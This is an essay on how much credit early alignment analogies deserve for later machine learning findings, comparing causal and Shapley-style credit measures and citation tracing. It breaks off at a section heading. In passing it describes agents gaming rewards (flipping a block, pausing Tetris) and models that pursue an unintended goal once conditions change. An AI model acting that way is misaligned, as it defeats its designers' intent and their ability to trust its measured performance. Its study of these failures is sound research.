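# How much machine learning research should alignment analogies be credited with?

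## The analogies, the machine learning findings and the dispute over credit

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Its early writers had few capable systems to examine, so they reasoned by analogy with genies, enchanted kings, biological evolution and governments that steer by statistics. They used these analogies to predict how trained systems would go wrong. Machine learning researchers working on ordinary problems, such as recognizing objects in photographs, later reported failures that look much like the predicted ones, often without citing the alignment writers.

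Two papers show the puzzle. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined an agent that learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching doors, but going to red things would earn it just as much. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might head for the objects. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a real network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position, so when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing.

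Hubinger and colleagues explained their idea in 2019 by analogy with evolution, and Geirhos and colleagues explained theirs in 2020 using rats that sniff the paint on a maze's walls and students who cram for exams. The 2019 worry looks justified, but it does not follow that the 2020 paper drew on it.

### Three analogies

The oldest of the comparisons is the wish that comes true too literally. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his dinner turns to gold too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used Midas, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) to make a fairly technical point about objectives that leave things out. If a system can change many variables and its objective mentions only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad: "you get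 exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The idea predates the present field. In an essay for OpenMind, Russell quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

Alignment writers drew a different worry from evolution, that a model could pursue the wrong goal even if its training objective were perfectly good. Natural selection favors organisms that spread their genes, but it produced humans, who mostly care about things like food and love and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues compared evolution to the training algorithm and the human brain to the trained model. Both the algorithm and the model may search for good options, and nothing guarantees that they search by the same standard. The researchers called a trained model that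 runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, and predicted that such a model could score very well in training and then competently pursue something else once conditions change.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) traces public, non-academic discussion of this comparison back at least to 2016, in posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. It also notes that Singh and colleagues had made the comparison in 2010, in their work on reinforcement learning. Singh's group drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. They observed that an agent with limited experience or computing power will often earn *more* of the true reward if its designers train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

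Goodhart's law comes from economic policy, where the economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary targets in the 1970s. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI, the measure is the score a developer uses to train a system, and training makes that score a target. This is the least analogical of the three, because one could fairly say that the law applies to training literally.

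### Some machine learning terms

A machine learning system learns a rule from examples, called its training data. Researchers usually hold back a random part of their data as test data, to check that the rule also works on examples the system wasn't trained on. Because both parts come from the same source, a good test score shows only that the rule works on more data from that source.

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and the data in use. Geirhos and colleagues cite a system that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

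In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and a rule called the reward function assigns those rewards. Designers can write this rule down for some tasks, but nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer". Developers instead collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and use its score as the reward.

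### Five kinds of failure

Shortcut learning means learning a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may rely on the grass and miss a cow on a beach. A student who passes a multiple-choice exam by memorizing the chapter has done something similar.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. Similarly, two learner drivers may get identical marks on a test held in dry weather even though one of them is hopeless on ice, and the examiner cannot tell which. If the training data simply reward a bad rule, one would expect every model trained on them to share the defect,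 whereas underspecified training yields models with different defects, even when the researchers change only the random numbers that start the process. The two ideas overlap because those models can rely on different shortcuts.

In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, a new waiter might learn the job by copying a good colleague, then move to a shift with a bad one and copy him just as skillfully. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to follow a good guide in a simulated landscape, then followed a bad one even as its reward visibly dropped. The paper treats goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures. An agent that gets stuck in a corner has generalized badly, but it has not shown a wrong goal.

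*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose. Other researchers call this reward hacking. The paper's everyday example is a student who copies homework. In one of its machine examples, designers wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

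Reward overoptimization is the version in which true performance first improves and then falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when training pushed a reward model's score higher and higher. The same can happen in schools. Some exam practice raises both pupils' marks and their grasp of the subject, but if a school drops everything else for drill, marks improve while pupils end up worse educated.

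Langosco and colleagues distinguish the wish-like failures from the evolution-like ones by reward. An agent that games a specification scores well on the reward its designers wrote, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on it. The categories still overlap. Geirhos and colleagues classify a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing as shortcut learning, though most people would call it specification gaming. This matters for credit because if a category is broad enough, almost any prediction will match almost any finding.

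### What people use an analogy for

An analogy can illustrate a point, suggest research, or serve as evidence, and it often does more than one of these. Krakovna and colleagues use Midas as an illustration, and their argument does not depend on him. Hubinger and colleagues, in a footnote, call evolution "an evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny, but add that it is also, to some extent, an existence proof. Calling it an existence proof treats it as evidence, since at least one optimizing process has produced creatures with aims of their own. How far that bears on neural networks depends on how similar evolution is to the process that trains them.

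The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) divides the roles of analogy slightly differently, into heuristic (helping discovery), justificatory (supporting a conclusion) and programmatic (shaping a line of research for years). Here, both the heuristic and the programmatic role count as suggesting research. One of its examples is a clear case of an analogy doing this. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against muscle spasms and saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's other effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

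Schaumann's analogy was good because of the tests it prompted, not because the two drugs were alike in general. An illustration succeeds if the reader understands, and an analogy offered as evidence succeeds if the two things are alike in the respects that matter, but an analogy that suggests research can only be as good as the research people did because of it. It therefore deserves less credit if others would soon have done the same research without it. If another laboratory was about to give meperidine to rats for unrelated reasons, the curled tails brought the painkiller's discovery forward by a few months at most. Likewise, if Geirhos and colleagues reached shortcut learning by way of rats and students, they did not need the analogy with evolution.

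A finding by people who never read a prediction supports it better than a finding by its admirers, because groups working independently are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group looking for a certain failure has a one in five chance of reporting it by mistake when it is not real. Two groups working separately will both be mistaken one time in twenty-five. If the second group instead borrows the first group's set-up and its way of reading the results, their mistakes tend to occur together, and the figure stays closer to one in five. That independence also means the finding does less for the predictor's claim to credit.

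Langosco and colleagues took the idea for one of their maze experiments from a post by Hubinger on the AI Alignment Forum, and for another from a post there by Matthew Barnett. This borrowing makes the influence easy to see, but it also means the experimenters set up conditions in which the failure was likely. Their results show that the failure can happen, but are weaker evidence of how often it happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

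An analogy can also be influential and wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched their spectral lines for the patterns of a vibrating string or fork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how the comparison guided research for years, until quantum theory explained spectra differently.

Shortcut learning only partly supports the claim that "the prediction came true". It is good support for the broad claim that success in training does not establish what a system has learned, but weak support for the narrower claim about learned goals. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about models that run an internal search. A network that sorts stars from moons by their position runs no such search, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

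### Two communities that share people

Alignment and mainstream machine learning are to some extent separate camps. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment to the work of Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years before the article appeared. Much of the discussion takes place on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Much of the money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. The largest donor named in the article, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and Transformer's own main funder), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Mainstream researchers publish at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor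 at the University of Montreal.

Krueger also co-wrote the goal misgeneralization paper with Langosco. The paper had funding from Open Philanthropy and appeared at ICML, and its team met through a program called the AI Safety Camp. Lee Sharkey, another co-author, was at the University of Tübingen, as were Geirhos and several of his co-authors, though this doesn't show that either group read the other's work. Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization and then the 2020 piece on specification gaming. John Schulman co-wrote the paper on reward overoptimization and an early agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). He also co-developed the standard training algorithm that Langosco's team used for its agents, so it is hard to say which camp he belongs to. The meaning of "alignment" is itself unsettled. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*,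 a 2026 ICML position paper, finds several distinct concepts of alignment in the machine learning literature and argues that work which advances one can set back another.

Below, "mainstream machine learning" means research that appeared in the field's ordinary venues and was not motivated by alignment. Some papers will be borderline cases.

The dispute over credit roughly follows this blurred border. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that alignment's concepts have repeatedly described language models better than mainstream concepts have. He gives the example of situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, which had no natural place in the older way of thinking. Researchers in natural language processing, meanwhile, complain to the publication Transformer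 that newcomers from the safety world "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Neither claim settles much. Ngo is reporting impressions from inside one camp, and he grants that mainstream researchers are good at making alignment people more precise and better read. The complaint about rediscovery concerns interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, and not the three analogies.

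Ngo also thinks that translating alignment ideas into mainstream terms damaged them. His example is goal misgeneralization, where he thinks the real difficulty is that "correct" generalization is not well defined. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* likewise objects that the term is misleading. If these objections are right, the experiments most clearly derived from the evolution analogy tested an idea that some of the analogy's defenders do not recognize as theirs.

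## What it means to credit an analogy with research

The claim that "the evolution analogy deserves credit for research on how models generalize" is too vague to check. A checkable version would specify the idea, the piece of research, what the idea contributed to it, and what would have happened without the idea.

The last of these is easy to leave out, but it can change the answer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if she would otherwise have left the shop with nothing, but not if she would otherwise have paid for the same cake. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, conclude that causal claims contain unstated contrasts: one thing *rather than another* caused the result.

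How much credit an analogy deserves depends on whether researchers would have had the idea without it. If Hubinger and colleagues had never thought about evolution, perhaps they would not have predicted that a model could competently pursue the wrong goal. But their example of a maze with red doors makes sense without any biology. If they would have thought of the maze anyway, they deserve credit for the prediction and the analogy deserves rather little.

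### What an analogy can supply

An analogy can give research a name, a prediction, a choice of problem or an experimental design, or it can attract researchers. Evidence that it did one of these things is often not evidence that it did the others.

Names are the easiest to trace, because anyone can search for a word. But they are the weakest evidence that an analogy influenced the research, because a researcher can put the label "reward hacking" on an experiment that was already half finished.

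A prediction requires a dated text from before the finding, specific enough that some plausible result would have contradicted it. The text doesn't need to have had any readers. If Hubinger and colleagues had never shown anyone their 2019 paper, its red doors example would be just as good a prediction, although it could not have influenced anybody.

Credit for the choice of a problem, by contrast, depends on whether the analogy influenced that choice. The analogy need not be right, as the comparison of atoms with tuning forks shows. The evidence has to bear on what the researchers would have worked on otherwise, so useful sources include grant proposals, earlier papers and acknowledgments. A citation alone is weak evidence, since researchers often add citations after they have done the work.

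An experiment's design is easier to trace to its source than the question behind it, because many of the design's details are arbitrary. Two groups might separately wonder whether agents learn the wrong goals, but they are unlikely to build the same maze. Langosco and colleagues borrowed their maze from Hubinger, so we know where their design came from, but we don't know whether they would have tested the same idea in a different maze without his.

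Recruits call for biographical evidence, and an analogy that brought someone into the field has some claim on work that never mentions it.

### The but-for test

The simplest measure of the credit a contribution earns is the but-for test, which is whether the result would exist without the contribution. The credit is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened otherwise. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes and criticizes a passage in which William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, applies this measure to doing good in general. David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973, describing a cause as "something that makes a difference".

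Lewis also held that when we imagine a cause away, we should hold the past fixed and not reason backward. To judge fairly how much research came from comparing training with evolution, we should remove only the analogy and keep the worry about AI, the datasets and the computers as they were. If we instead assume that without the analogy people must have been less worried about AI, and so fewer of them would have studied generalization, we credit the analogy with research that merely had the same cause.

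For example, suppose a finding produces 10 units of useful research a year from its discovery until the start of 2026. Group A makes the finding at the start of 2019, and Group B makes it independently at the start of 2020. A alone would have produced seven years of benefit, or 70 units, and B alone would have produced 60. Together they produce 70, because B only repeats A's finding.

A's but-for credit is 70 − 60 = 10, and B's is 70 − 70 = 0. Nobody gets credit for the remaining 60 units of research, even though someone produced the finding.

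Philosophers have known about two forms of this problem for decades. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each would have been enough, as when several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In preemption, one cause produces the effect before a backup can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The philosopher Ned Hall devised another case, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the place where it stood. The dictator would have died without the assassin who fired, and the bottle would have broken without Suzy, so neither the assassin nor Suzy passes the but-for test, even though they obviously caused the death and the breakage.

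Groups A and B are like Suzy and Billy, because B carried on to the end. The assassins are more like two laboratories where one drops its project after hearing that the other has published. This case is harder for a historian, because an abandoned project usually doesn't produce a paper. A single paper on a subject therefore doesn't show that only one group was close to the result.

Lewis tried to repair the theory with chains of dependence. The dictator's death depends on the bullet in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. This works for the assassins but not for Suzy, since Billy's rock is on its way the whole time. Chains also count too many things as causes. In another of Hall's examples, a rolling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking allows the hiker to walk on, but nobody would credit the boulder with the walk. For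 much the same reason, an analogy so bad that it provokes a useful rebuttal shouldn't be credited with the rebuttal.

### How much earlier?

One way to rescue the but-for test is to describe the result more narrowly. Without Suzy the bottle would have broken a moment later, so the shattering *at that instant* does depend on her. Lewis did not want to define events this finely in general, because a big dinner that slows a poison would then count as a cause of death. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

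The same seems right for group A. The group caused the finding to arrive in 2019 instead of 2020. This one-year difference is A's time advance.

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. On this view, as *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary, explains, the discovery's value is the value of having the information in the meantime. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He thinks that getting an answer a few years sooner matters little in much of mathematics and philosophy, but may matter a great deal on questions such as AI safety.

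In symbols, let $t_1$ be the date when the result arrived, $t_0$ the date when it would have arrived without the idea, and $r(t)$ the value per year of having it at time $t$. The credit is then

$$C = \int_{t_1}^{t_0} r(t)\,dt.$$

For group A this is 10 units a year for one year, the same as the but-for figure. The formula is still useful because it shows what the figure depends on. If nobody reads A's paper until 2021, $r$ is zero throughout 2019 and the advance is worth nothing. If a hospital is about to install a faulty system in the summer of 2019, that one year could be worth more than all the others. If later discoveries depend on this one, each of them may also arrive a year earlier.

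Solving a problem early also frees whoever would have solved it later to do something else, an effect the reading group's summary calls replaceability. In the example, A gets no credit for this because B never heard of the result and spent its time finding it again.

Nobody observes $t_0$ directly. In this example, we can infer it from group B, which worked independently and finished in 2020. If B had read A's paper first, the date B finished would be much weaker evidence of $t_0$. Most real cases have no such independent group, so one has to estimate $t_0$ from other evidence, including how often discoveries have duplicates.

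Time advance also leaves out differences in how an event happens. Lewis revised his theory in 2000 so that causes could affect whether, when *and how* an event happens. The same experiment might be presented as a warning about machines with their own goals or as a note about badly chosen photographs, and readers might do quite different things next.

### Responsibility by degrees

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election that Mr. B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference, so by the but-for test no voter caused the victory. They propose to measure how far the result was from hinging on a given voter. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other facts one would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. The degree of responsibility is

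$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

or zero if the thing was not a cause at all. In the 11–0 election, five of the other voters would have to switch before the remaining six votes became decisive, so $k = 5$ and each voter's degree is 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5, every vote for him is already decisive, so $k = 0$ and each of those six voters has degree 1.

Applying this to the two groups requires choosing an outcome. If the outcome is "the field has the finding by the end of 2020", A and B each have a degree of 1/2, because the outcome would have depended on either one if the other had failed. If the outcome is instead "the field has the finding by the end of 2019", A's degree is 1 and B's is 0.

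The numbers also depend on how one models the events, as Chockler and Halpern show with the rocks. If the model includes only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, Suzy and Billy get 1/2 each. If it also includes whose rock hits, Billy gets 0, and Suzy gets 1 or 1/2, depending on whether one may imagine that Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. Likewise, a historian who records which group the field learned from would give B no credit.

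This measure of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define the degree of blame, which is roughly the responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. The definition works equally well for credit. Suppose that when group A started, it thought there was an even chance that another group would make the same finding by the end of 2020. A's responsibility for the finding's existing by then would be 1/2 if the other group succeeded and 1 if it didn't, so its expected responsibility is 3/4.

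Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. But the degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole. The six winning voters in the 6–5 election have a combined responsibility of 6, so dividing a prize among them would require a further rule.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out another weakness, which is that the measure considers only the smallest coalition to which a contributor belongs. In its example, player 3 can bring about the outcome with either player 1 or player 2 and is needed in both pairs, yet all three players get 1/2. If player 3 is the only laboratory able to run an experiment, and players 1 and 2 are essays that could each have suggested it, most people would want to give the laboratory more credit.

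### Dividing up the whole

The Shapley value does give the laboratory more. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it as a way to divide what a group earns together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random." Let $v(S)$ be what a set $S$ of contributors would achieve without the rest. Put all the contributors in a random order, with every order equally likely, and let $P_i$ be those who come before contributor $i$. Then $i$'s share is

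$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big].$$

Each contributor's credit is the amount it adds when it joins those before it, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

Two groups can arrive in only two orders. If A arrives first, A adds 70 and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, B adds 60 and A adds 10. A's average is 40 and B's is 30, which together make 70. Shapley notes that this averaging is the only rule that satisfies a few simple conditions: contributors who add the same get the same share, the shares sum to the total, and a contributor's shares in separate projects can be added up.

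But-for credits can also add up to more than the total. Change the example so that A has the idea and B has the only suitable test environment. Neither can make the finding alone, but together they make it at the start of 2019. Each group's but-for credit is now 70, so together they can claim 140 units of credit for 70 units of research. Each group's Shapley credit is 35.

| Measure | A finds it in 2019, B in 2020 | Both groups needed |
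|---|---|---|
| But-for credit | A 10, B 0 | A 70, B 70 |
| Time advance | A one year, B none | At least seven years each |
| Degree of responsibility, for the finding existing by the end of 2020 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1, B 1 |
| Shapley credit | A 40, B 30 | A 35, B 35 |

Counting the same good twice can lead to bad decisions. In an example from Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019), Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project worth 15 units, which needs both of them, or two separate projects worth 10 units each. Under the but-for test, each would be responsible for 15 units if they fund the joint project, but only 10 if they fund separate ones. So they both choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20.

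The Shapley value also gives a sensible answer when one ingredient is scarce and another is common. Shapley imagines a market where a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. If one person has a left glove and another has a right glove, they get 50 cents each. If two people have right gloves and only one has a left, each owner of a right glove gets about 17 cents. With eight right gloves, each owner gets about 1.4 cents. I suspect analogies are often like the right gloves. If any of eight comparisons could have suggested an experiment that only one laboratory could run, the comparison that did suggest it deserves a very small share of the credit.

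Now suppose that A got its idea from an analogy and would have found nothing without it, while B works alone as before. This makes three contributors, and six orders in which they can be added. Averaging over those orders gives 15 units of credit to the analogy, 15 to A and 40 to B. The analogy and A each have a but-for credit of 10, because without either one the field would have waited one year for B.

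But B's share has risen from 30 to 40 only because A's side now counts as two contributors. Sempere finds the same problem in an invented vaccination drive in India. A charity that sends reminders gets a Shapley share of 250,000 people vaccinated if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

I think it is a serious problem for crediting ideas that there is no natural way to count the contributors to a paper. A paper has authors, but it also depends on a training algorithm, a dataset, earlier papers and perhaps an analogy. Each added contributor also doubles the number of coalitions, or combinations of contributors, whose results we have to guess. Ten contributors make 1,024 coalitions, and we have observed the result of only one.

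### Praise, funding and trust

The useful measures for funding decisions are but-for credit and time advance, calculated given what other people are already going to do. A funder who knows in 2018 that A will succeed gains nothing by paying for B, even though B's Shapley credit is 30. The same applies to Alice if Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and cannot take it back. She adds 15 units by joining him and 10 by going alone, but her Shapley share would be 7.5 with Bob and 10 alone. If she followed her Shapley share, she would go alone and make the world 5 units worse off. Shapley shares are better guides while everyone can still change plans together.

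But a funder rarely knows that A will succeed. If A has an even chance of failing completely, funding B is worth half of 60, or 30 units on average, and it would be unfair to call that money wasted just because A succeeded. A commenter makes a similar point under *The Function of Prizes*, a blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson calls simultaneous discovery a waste. The commenter argues that, because luck plays a part, a prize small enough to rule out two solutions would also raise the risk of getting none.

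Hanson's post is mainly about praise. Two simultaneous discoverers both deserve a prize if prizes exist to identify talented people, but neither does if prizes exist to encourage progress, because each made almost no difference. In practice, science follows the priority rule, which rewards whoever was first and gives the others little or nothing, however close they were. In the example, A would get 70 and B none. Michael Strevens defends the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as an efficient way to spread effort across research programs. But Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that it systematically discourages replication, and Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020) that it looks less fair when you consider how news of a discovery spreads.

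The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility seem better than the but-for test for assigning praise, because B did nearly as well as A, only later. Neither measures merit, however, because a lucky guess and a careful argument get the same score if they lead to the same experiment. Expected responsibility helps a little, since it depends on what someone had reason to believe. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which both matter to whether someone deserves praise.

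How far to trust the next analogy depends on how often earlier predictions from the same source were right, counting those forgotten because they failed. None of the four measures shows this, because they measure what the predictions caused. For example, a prediction published in 2016 and confirmed in 2020 by people who never read it has a time advance of zero, even though it was right four years early.

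How much a successful prediction should raise trust in an analogy depends mostly on how specific the prediction was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reliable analogy's predictions come true nine times in ten. If this prediction would come true only one time in ten when the analogy is unreliable, its success multiplies the odds that the analogy is reliable by nine. If the prediction is so broad that it would come true eight times in ten even when the analogy is unreliable, its success raises those odds by only an eighth.

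## Tracing citations from an analogy to an experiment

Most of these judgments depend on whether one group learned of an idea from another. People usually check this in the later paper's reference list. That can mislead, because researchers cite works that hardly affected them and leave out works that influenced them.

### The procedure

The first step is to date the earliest text that states the idea in each community, and the earliest sign that the later researchers were already working on their version, such as a workshop talk or a draft. Publication dates are not enough, because an essay that appeared in June cannot have suggested an experiment that ran in March, even if the paper about the experiment came out in December. Authors revise web pages, so it is worth finding an archived copy from the right month.

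The next step is to read the later paper's reference list and find the sentence in which each relevant reference occurs. Searching the text for the idea's name can also turn up uses without a reference. The position of a reference matters too. *Should Citations be Counted Separately from Each Originating Section* (2019) describes two analyses in which references in introductions were judged less important than those in the methods, results and discussion. One reason is that an introductory reference could often be replaced by another paper that makes the same point. A reference that stands alone also tends to be more significant than one in a string of six.

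The next step is to classify the reference by its role in the sentence. "We test the failure that Smith predicted" makes Smith the source of the question, and "we use Smith's maze" makes Smith the source of the method. "Related problems include Smith's" is background. A courtesy reference, which authors add to please a colleague or a reviewer, usually looks exactly like background. Researchers who study citation call a reference perfunctory if it seems only to acknowledge that similar work exists.

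Published schemes for classifying citations disagree about what counts as "motivation." *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes an automatic classifier, reserves the label for works that directly inspired the research problem. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) also applies it to works that merely illustrate a need for something, such as data. Even with this looser definition, people labeling references in language-processing papers by hand found only 98 motivation references, against 1,021 background ones. The researchers had searched for extra motivation references, so the real proportion is lower. The labelers also judged only 7 percent of the 98 essential to the paper that cited them. Counts going back to Moravcsik and Murugesan's in 1975 also show an excess of background references. But the review *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) notes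 that every study introduces its own system, so the exact proportions are hard to compare.

The next step after checking the reference list is to look for routes that bypass it, such as acknowledgments, shared authors and talks. The story about rats in the shortcut-learning paper came by such a route. Geirhos and colleagues explain in a footnote that Nicholas Rawlins told it to one of them, Felix Wichmann, in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in November 2019. They cite no publication for the story, so an outsider could hardly have traced it without the footnote.

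Finally, it helps to ask the authors, who know things that few documents record, including what they would have worked on without the analogy. But people forget, and few like to say that someone else had the idea, so it is better to ask where the idea came from before mentioning the analogy, to ask co-authors separately, and to compare their answers with old drafts and emails.

### References to works that had little influence

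Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues tried the last step on a large scale in *Status drives how we cite* (2020). They emailed 63,049 researchers who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two works that their paper cited. Of these, 9,380 rated 17,154 references by how much each had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without the reference) to 5 (the reference had motivated the entire project). About 54 percent of the references got a 1 or a 2, where a 2 meant something like an added sentence or two in the discussion.

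The survey also asked when authors first found each work. They found about 58 percent of the works before the project began or early in it. They found the other 42 percent or so during the analysis or later, which is usually too late to have suggested the question. References they found while drafting the manuscript scored about one point lower for influence than those they knew before the project.

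Teplitskiy and colleagues found that references to obscure papers were less likely to reflect a major influence than references to famous ones, even though citing an obscure paper does little to make an author look learned. They estimated that a cited paper had a 6 percent chance of being a major influence if it had a single citation, 16 percent if it had 1,000, and 21 percent if it had 10,000. Authors tended to discover famous papers early, often through colleagues or talks, and obscure ones late, by searching a database, when they had probably already made their main choices.

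These numbers may not carry over to machine learning. The survey covered 15 fields, including linguistics and electrical engineering but not machine learning, and only about 15 percent of the authors who were emailed finished the questionnaire. The 54 percent may also be too high. The researchers picked many of the cited papers evenly across citation ranks, so their sample has more rarely cited works than ordinary reference lists do. If authors understate how much others influenced them, the figure would be inflated further.

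Researchers sometimes cite papers for reasons that have little to do with research. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports on a survey of about 200 researchers. About a third said they would cite papers from a journal to please its editors, and a quarter said they would cite papers to stay on good terms with colleagues. Roughly a tenth would copy a reference from another paper without reading the cited work.

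References can also be wrong about what the cited work found. The writer Gwern Branwen gives an example in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described a neural network that was meant to tell wolves from dogs but had, by his account, accidentally learned to detect snow. Branwen checked the source, a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, who had trained the bad classifier on purpose to see whether people could spot what was wrong with it. The wolf example is therefore not a case of researchers stumbling on a predicted failure.

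### Influence without a reference

A discovery can also become so familiar that people stop citing it. Physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" in 1968 and considered it the highest form of acknowledgment.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, counted "hidden citations", in which a paper mentions a discovery but cites none of the papers that introduced it. They used a program to find phrases that almost always refer to one discovery, such as "quantum discord", and to match each phrase with the discovery's original papers. Across 343 topics in physics, original papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, while the 1981 paper on cosmic inflation had 8.8. The researchers call figures for individual papers provisional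 because their method works on whole topics. They found much the same pattern in computer science.

Hidden citations were more common for topics people discussed a lot, but the number of ordinary citations made almost no difference. For most of the topics the researchers examined closely, about 60 percent of the papers with a hidden citation cited another work, often a review, that cited the original. A historian can therefore recover many of these links by following the references one step further.

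The method only works for ideas with a distinctive name. It could detect a paper that mentions Goodhart's law without citing Goodhart, but not a researcher who read about King Midas, started worrying about incomplete objectives and never mentioned Midas. Searching for the name in older papers isn't enough either. In 79 percent of the original papers, neither the title nor the abstract contains the phrase that now identifies the discovery, probably because other people coined it later.

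Researchers also neglect older work in general. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62 percent of the works those papers cited were from the previous five years. Works at least ten years old made up about 30 percent of the citations in 2014, but only 17.5 percent in 2021. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) looked at 20 fields and found that the share of citations going to older work had declined in many of them. It had fallen from its peak by 12.8 percent in language processing and 5.5 percent in machine learning.

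The reason is unclear. Nguyen and Eger had suggested that a fast-growing field will cite newer papers because more of its papers are recent. Wahle and colleagues disagree. They divided the average age of the cited works by the logarithm of the number of papers and still found a decline of 10.4 percent in language processing. But this correction is too crude to settle the question, because the result falls as the number of papers grows, even if citing habits stay the same.

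Neither study shows that authors left out works they should have cited, which would take an expert to judge. A preference for recent work could help explain why a paper from 2020 doesn't mention Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, but not why it also omits Hubinger and colleagues' paper from only a year earlier.

### Why indexes undercount forum posts

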